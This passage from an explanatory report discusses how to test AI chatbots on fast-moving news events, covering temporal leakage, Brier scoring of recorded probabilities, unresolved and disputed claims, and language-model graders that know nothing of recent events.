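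Multiple-choice questions about cause and effect avoid that weakness. On these, the combined prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%, while asking it to think step by step lowered it to 25%. The paper attributes the drop to longer reasoning, which tends to bring up later events that then influence the answer. Asking a model to reason more may therefore make it worse at ignoring what it knows.

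### How later information gets into a test

Temporal leakage makes a system look better at judging new events than it is. The leakage can come from the model's training data, but also from other sources.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, compared forecasts of Google search trends before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. Errors after that date were about 15% higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% higher for DeepSeek-V3. Two models built only for forecasting numbers, which had not seen these data in training, did less than 2% worse in the later period. This suggests that the later trends were not much harder to predict from the numbers alone, and that the language models had probably relied on what they remembered for the earlier period. Some of the difference could also have arisen because the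 language models' background knowledge was more out of date after June 2024.

A search tool can expose a model to later information even when the model's training ended before the event. Suppose a tester restricts the tool to pages first published by 31 March 2025. A news article from that day may now give a higher death toll, because outlets often update a story at the same address. The Journal's two conflicting figures are a sign of this kind of editing. Filtering by publication date doesn't exclude these updates, so the tester also needs a copy of the page saved that day.

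Questions can also leak information about the outcome. If someone in June 2025 writes the question "How many people will the earthquake in Myanmar kill?" and tells the model that it is 1 March, the question reveals that there will be an earthquake. Even a neutral question, such as whether Myanmar will have a major earthquake that month, can hint at the answer if the tester only writes questions about countries that later made the news. A fair set of questions would include many countries where no major earthquake happened.

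### Recording a probability and waiting

The surest protection against leakage is to ask before anyone knows the answer. A tester records the probability each chatbot gives a claim, waits until the claim is known to be true or false, and then calculates the Brier score, which is the squared error of that probability. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that on the evening of 28 March, when the official toll was 144, two chatbots had given probabilities for four claims about the later official count.

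| Claim | Outcome | Chatbot A | A's score | Chatbot B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 by the end of 29 March | True | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Above 2,000 by the end of 30 March | False | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Above 3,000 by the end of 5 April | True | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| Above 5,000 by the end of 6 April | False | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | | 0.25 |

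Both chatbots leaned the right way on three of the four claims and the wrong way on the second. B was certain of its wrong answer, so it lost a full point there, twice as much as A lost on all four claims together. Because of that one mistake, B averaged 0.25, no better than a chatbot that said 50% every time.

Four claims about one earthquake are weak evidence about a chatbot, because they all depend on how fast officials counted the dead. Even a hundred unrelated claims give only a rough picture. If a perfectly calibrated chatbot gives each a 70% chance, the number that come true will usually be between 61 and 79.

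Waiting for claims to settle also delays the results. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Fable 5 after about three months, so a test that waited four months for a claim to settle would have scored an outdated model. Developers who want faster feedback can choose claims that settle within days, but the results may not apply to claims that take longer.

Some claims never settle, and those that do aren't a random sample. A chatbot that gave each Twitter rumour in Zubiaga and colleagues' study a 70% chance of being true would look perfectly calibrated on the 227 settled rumours, of which 70% were true. But if all 103 unresolved rumours were false, only 48% of the whole set would be true, and the chatbot's 70% estimate would be far too high. Its Brier score would be 0.30 on the whole set, compared with 0.21 on the settled rumours.

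Scoring early makes the sample less representative, because the false rumours typically took much longer to resolve than the true ones. A tester who stopped after six hours would have too many true rumours, which favours a chatbot that believes everything. To limit the problem, a tester can set the deadline in advance, report how many claims were still open, and calculate the score twice, counting all the open claims first as true and then as false.

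### When people disagree about what happened

Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about whether they make a claim true. This problem is familiar in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Polymarket, for example, had offered contracts on a US invasion of Venezuela. After the raid of 3 January 2026, it announced that a mission to capture Maduro did not by itself count as an invasion, and traders who had bet on one objected. Both sides accepted that US forces had entered the country, seized its president and left, but they disagreed about what counts as an invasion.

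Deciding whether the raid counted as an invasion would matter just as much for a chatbot's score. A chatbot that had given an invasion a 90% chance would score 0.01 if the raid counted and 0.81 if it didn't. Whoever settles the claims shouldn't see the forecasts first, because they could easily favour one side without meaning to.

More precise wording prevents many disputes. "The earthquake killed more than 5,000 people in Myanmar" is false by the military government's count and true by Mizzima's. "The military government will report more than 5,000 deaths by 6 April" is easy to settle, but it instead tests whether a chatbot can predict the announcements of a government that counted only part of the country. That may be a reasonable measure of forecasting skill, but it doesn't measure how well the chatbot can tell a reader how many people died.

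### Graders that have never heard of the event

Many tests use a language model as the grader, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grader's training data ends before the event, it may mark a true answer as false, just as ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. LiveNewsBench avoids this by giving its grader, GPT-4.1, the correct answer, so the grader only has to judge whether two short phrases mean the same thing. DailyReport's grader can search instead. Neither solution works well in the first hours of a story, when there is no settled answer and little reliable text to find.

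Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried giving the evaluator general advice instead of facts. They used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to list 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation, including appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They asked GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, to rate claims about later events from 1 to 7 for believability. It rated 40 true claims and 240 false ones that GPT-4o had written, each time in the role of one of 50 simulated US adults.

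| Briefing | Average rating of true claims minus false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| A prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| A reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false | 1.00 |
| The list of strategies | 1.61 |
| The list and the reminder | 2.06 |

With the list and the reminder, ratings of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and ratings of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. If the grader had only become stricter with all claims, both ratings would have fallen.

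A model may know something relevant about an event even if it happened after the training cutoff, so the researchers also tested what GPT-4o-mini knew. They asked it about 20 events, including when each one happened and what specific facts it could recall, and kept the eight for which it reported no reliable knowledge. Then they asked for its verdict on each false claim and the basis for that verdict. The model reported no basis for 108 of the 240 false claims and cited general knowledge for 122. General knowledge is enough, for example, to reject the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. The full briefing widened the gap by 1.38 points for claims with no reported basis and by 1.19 for claims where the model cited general knowledge.

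The probe relies on the model's own account of its knowledge, and FinDendro showed that such accounts can badly overstate or understate that knowledge. A stronger check would ask the grader questions about each event and score its answers. The probe matters even more for the second model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its training data runs to January 2025, after most of the events.

The briefing also affected Gemini 2.5 Flash differently. The list of strategies alone cut the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims lower but not false ones. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. A briefing that improves one grader can therefore make another worse, and testers will miss this if they try the briefing only on false claims.

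The experiment probably exaggerates how much the briefing would help with ordinary news. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims in equal numbers from five sets of instructions. Four of those sets, which produced about 192 of the claims, gave it information about the same persuasion strategies that the briefing taught the grader to recognise. Many of the true claims were plain statements of dates and numbers, so a grader could do well by separating dramatic claims from dull ones. That wouldn't help it choose between "1,002 people have died" and "1,644 people have died".

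Even this study's answer key includes an early death toll. One claim marked true is that at least 135 people were reported killed in the protests in Bangladesh in July and August 2024. In February 2025, the UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. "At least 135" is still true, but a grader with access to the UN's estimate could reasonably rate the claim as misleading and lose points because the key relies on the earlier figure.
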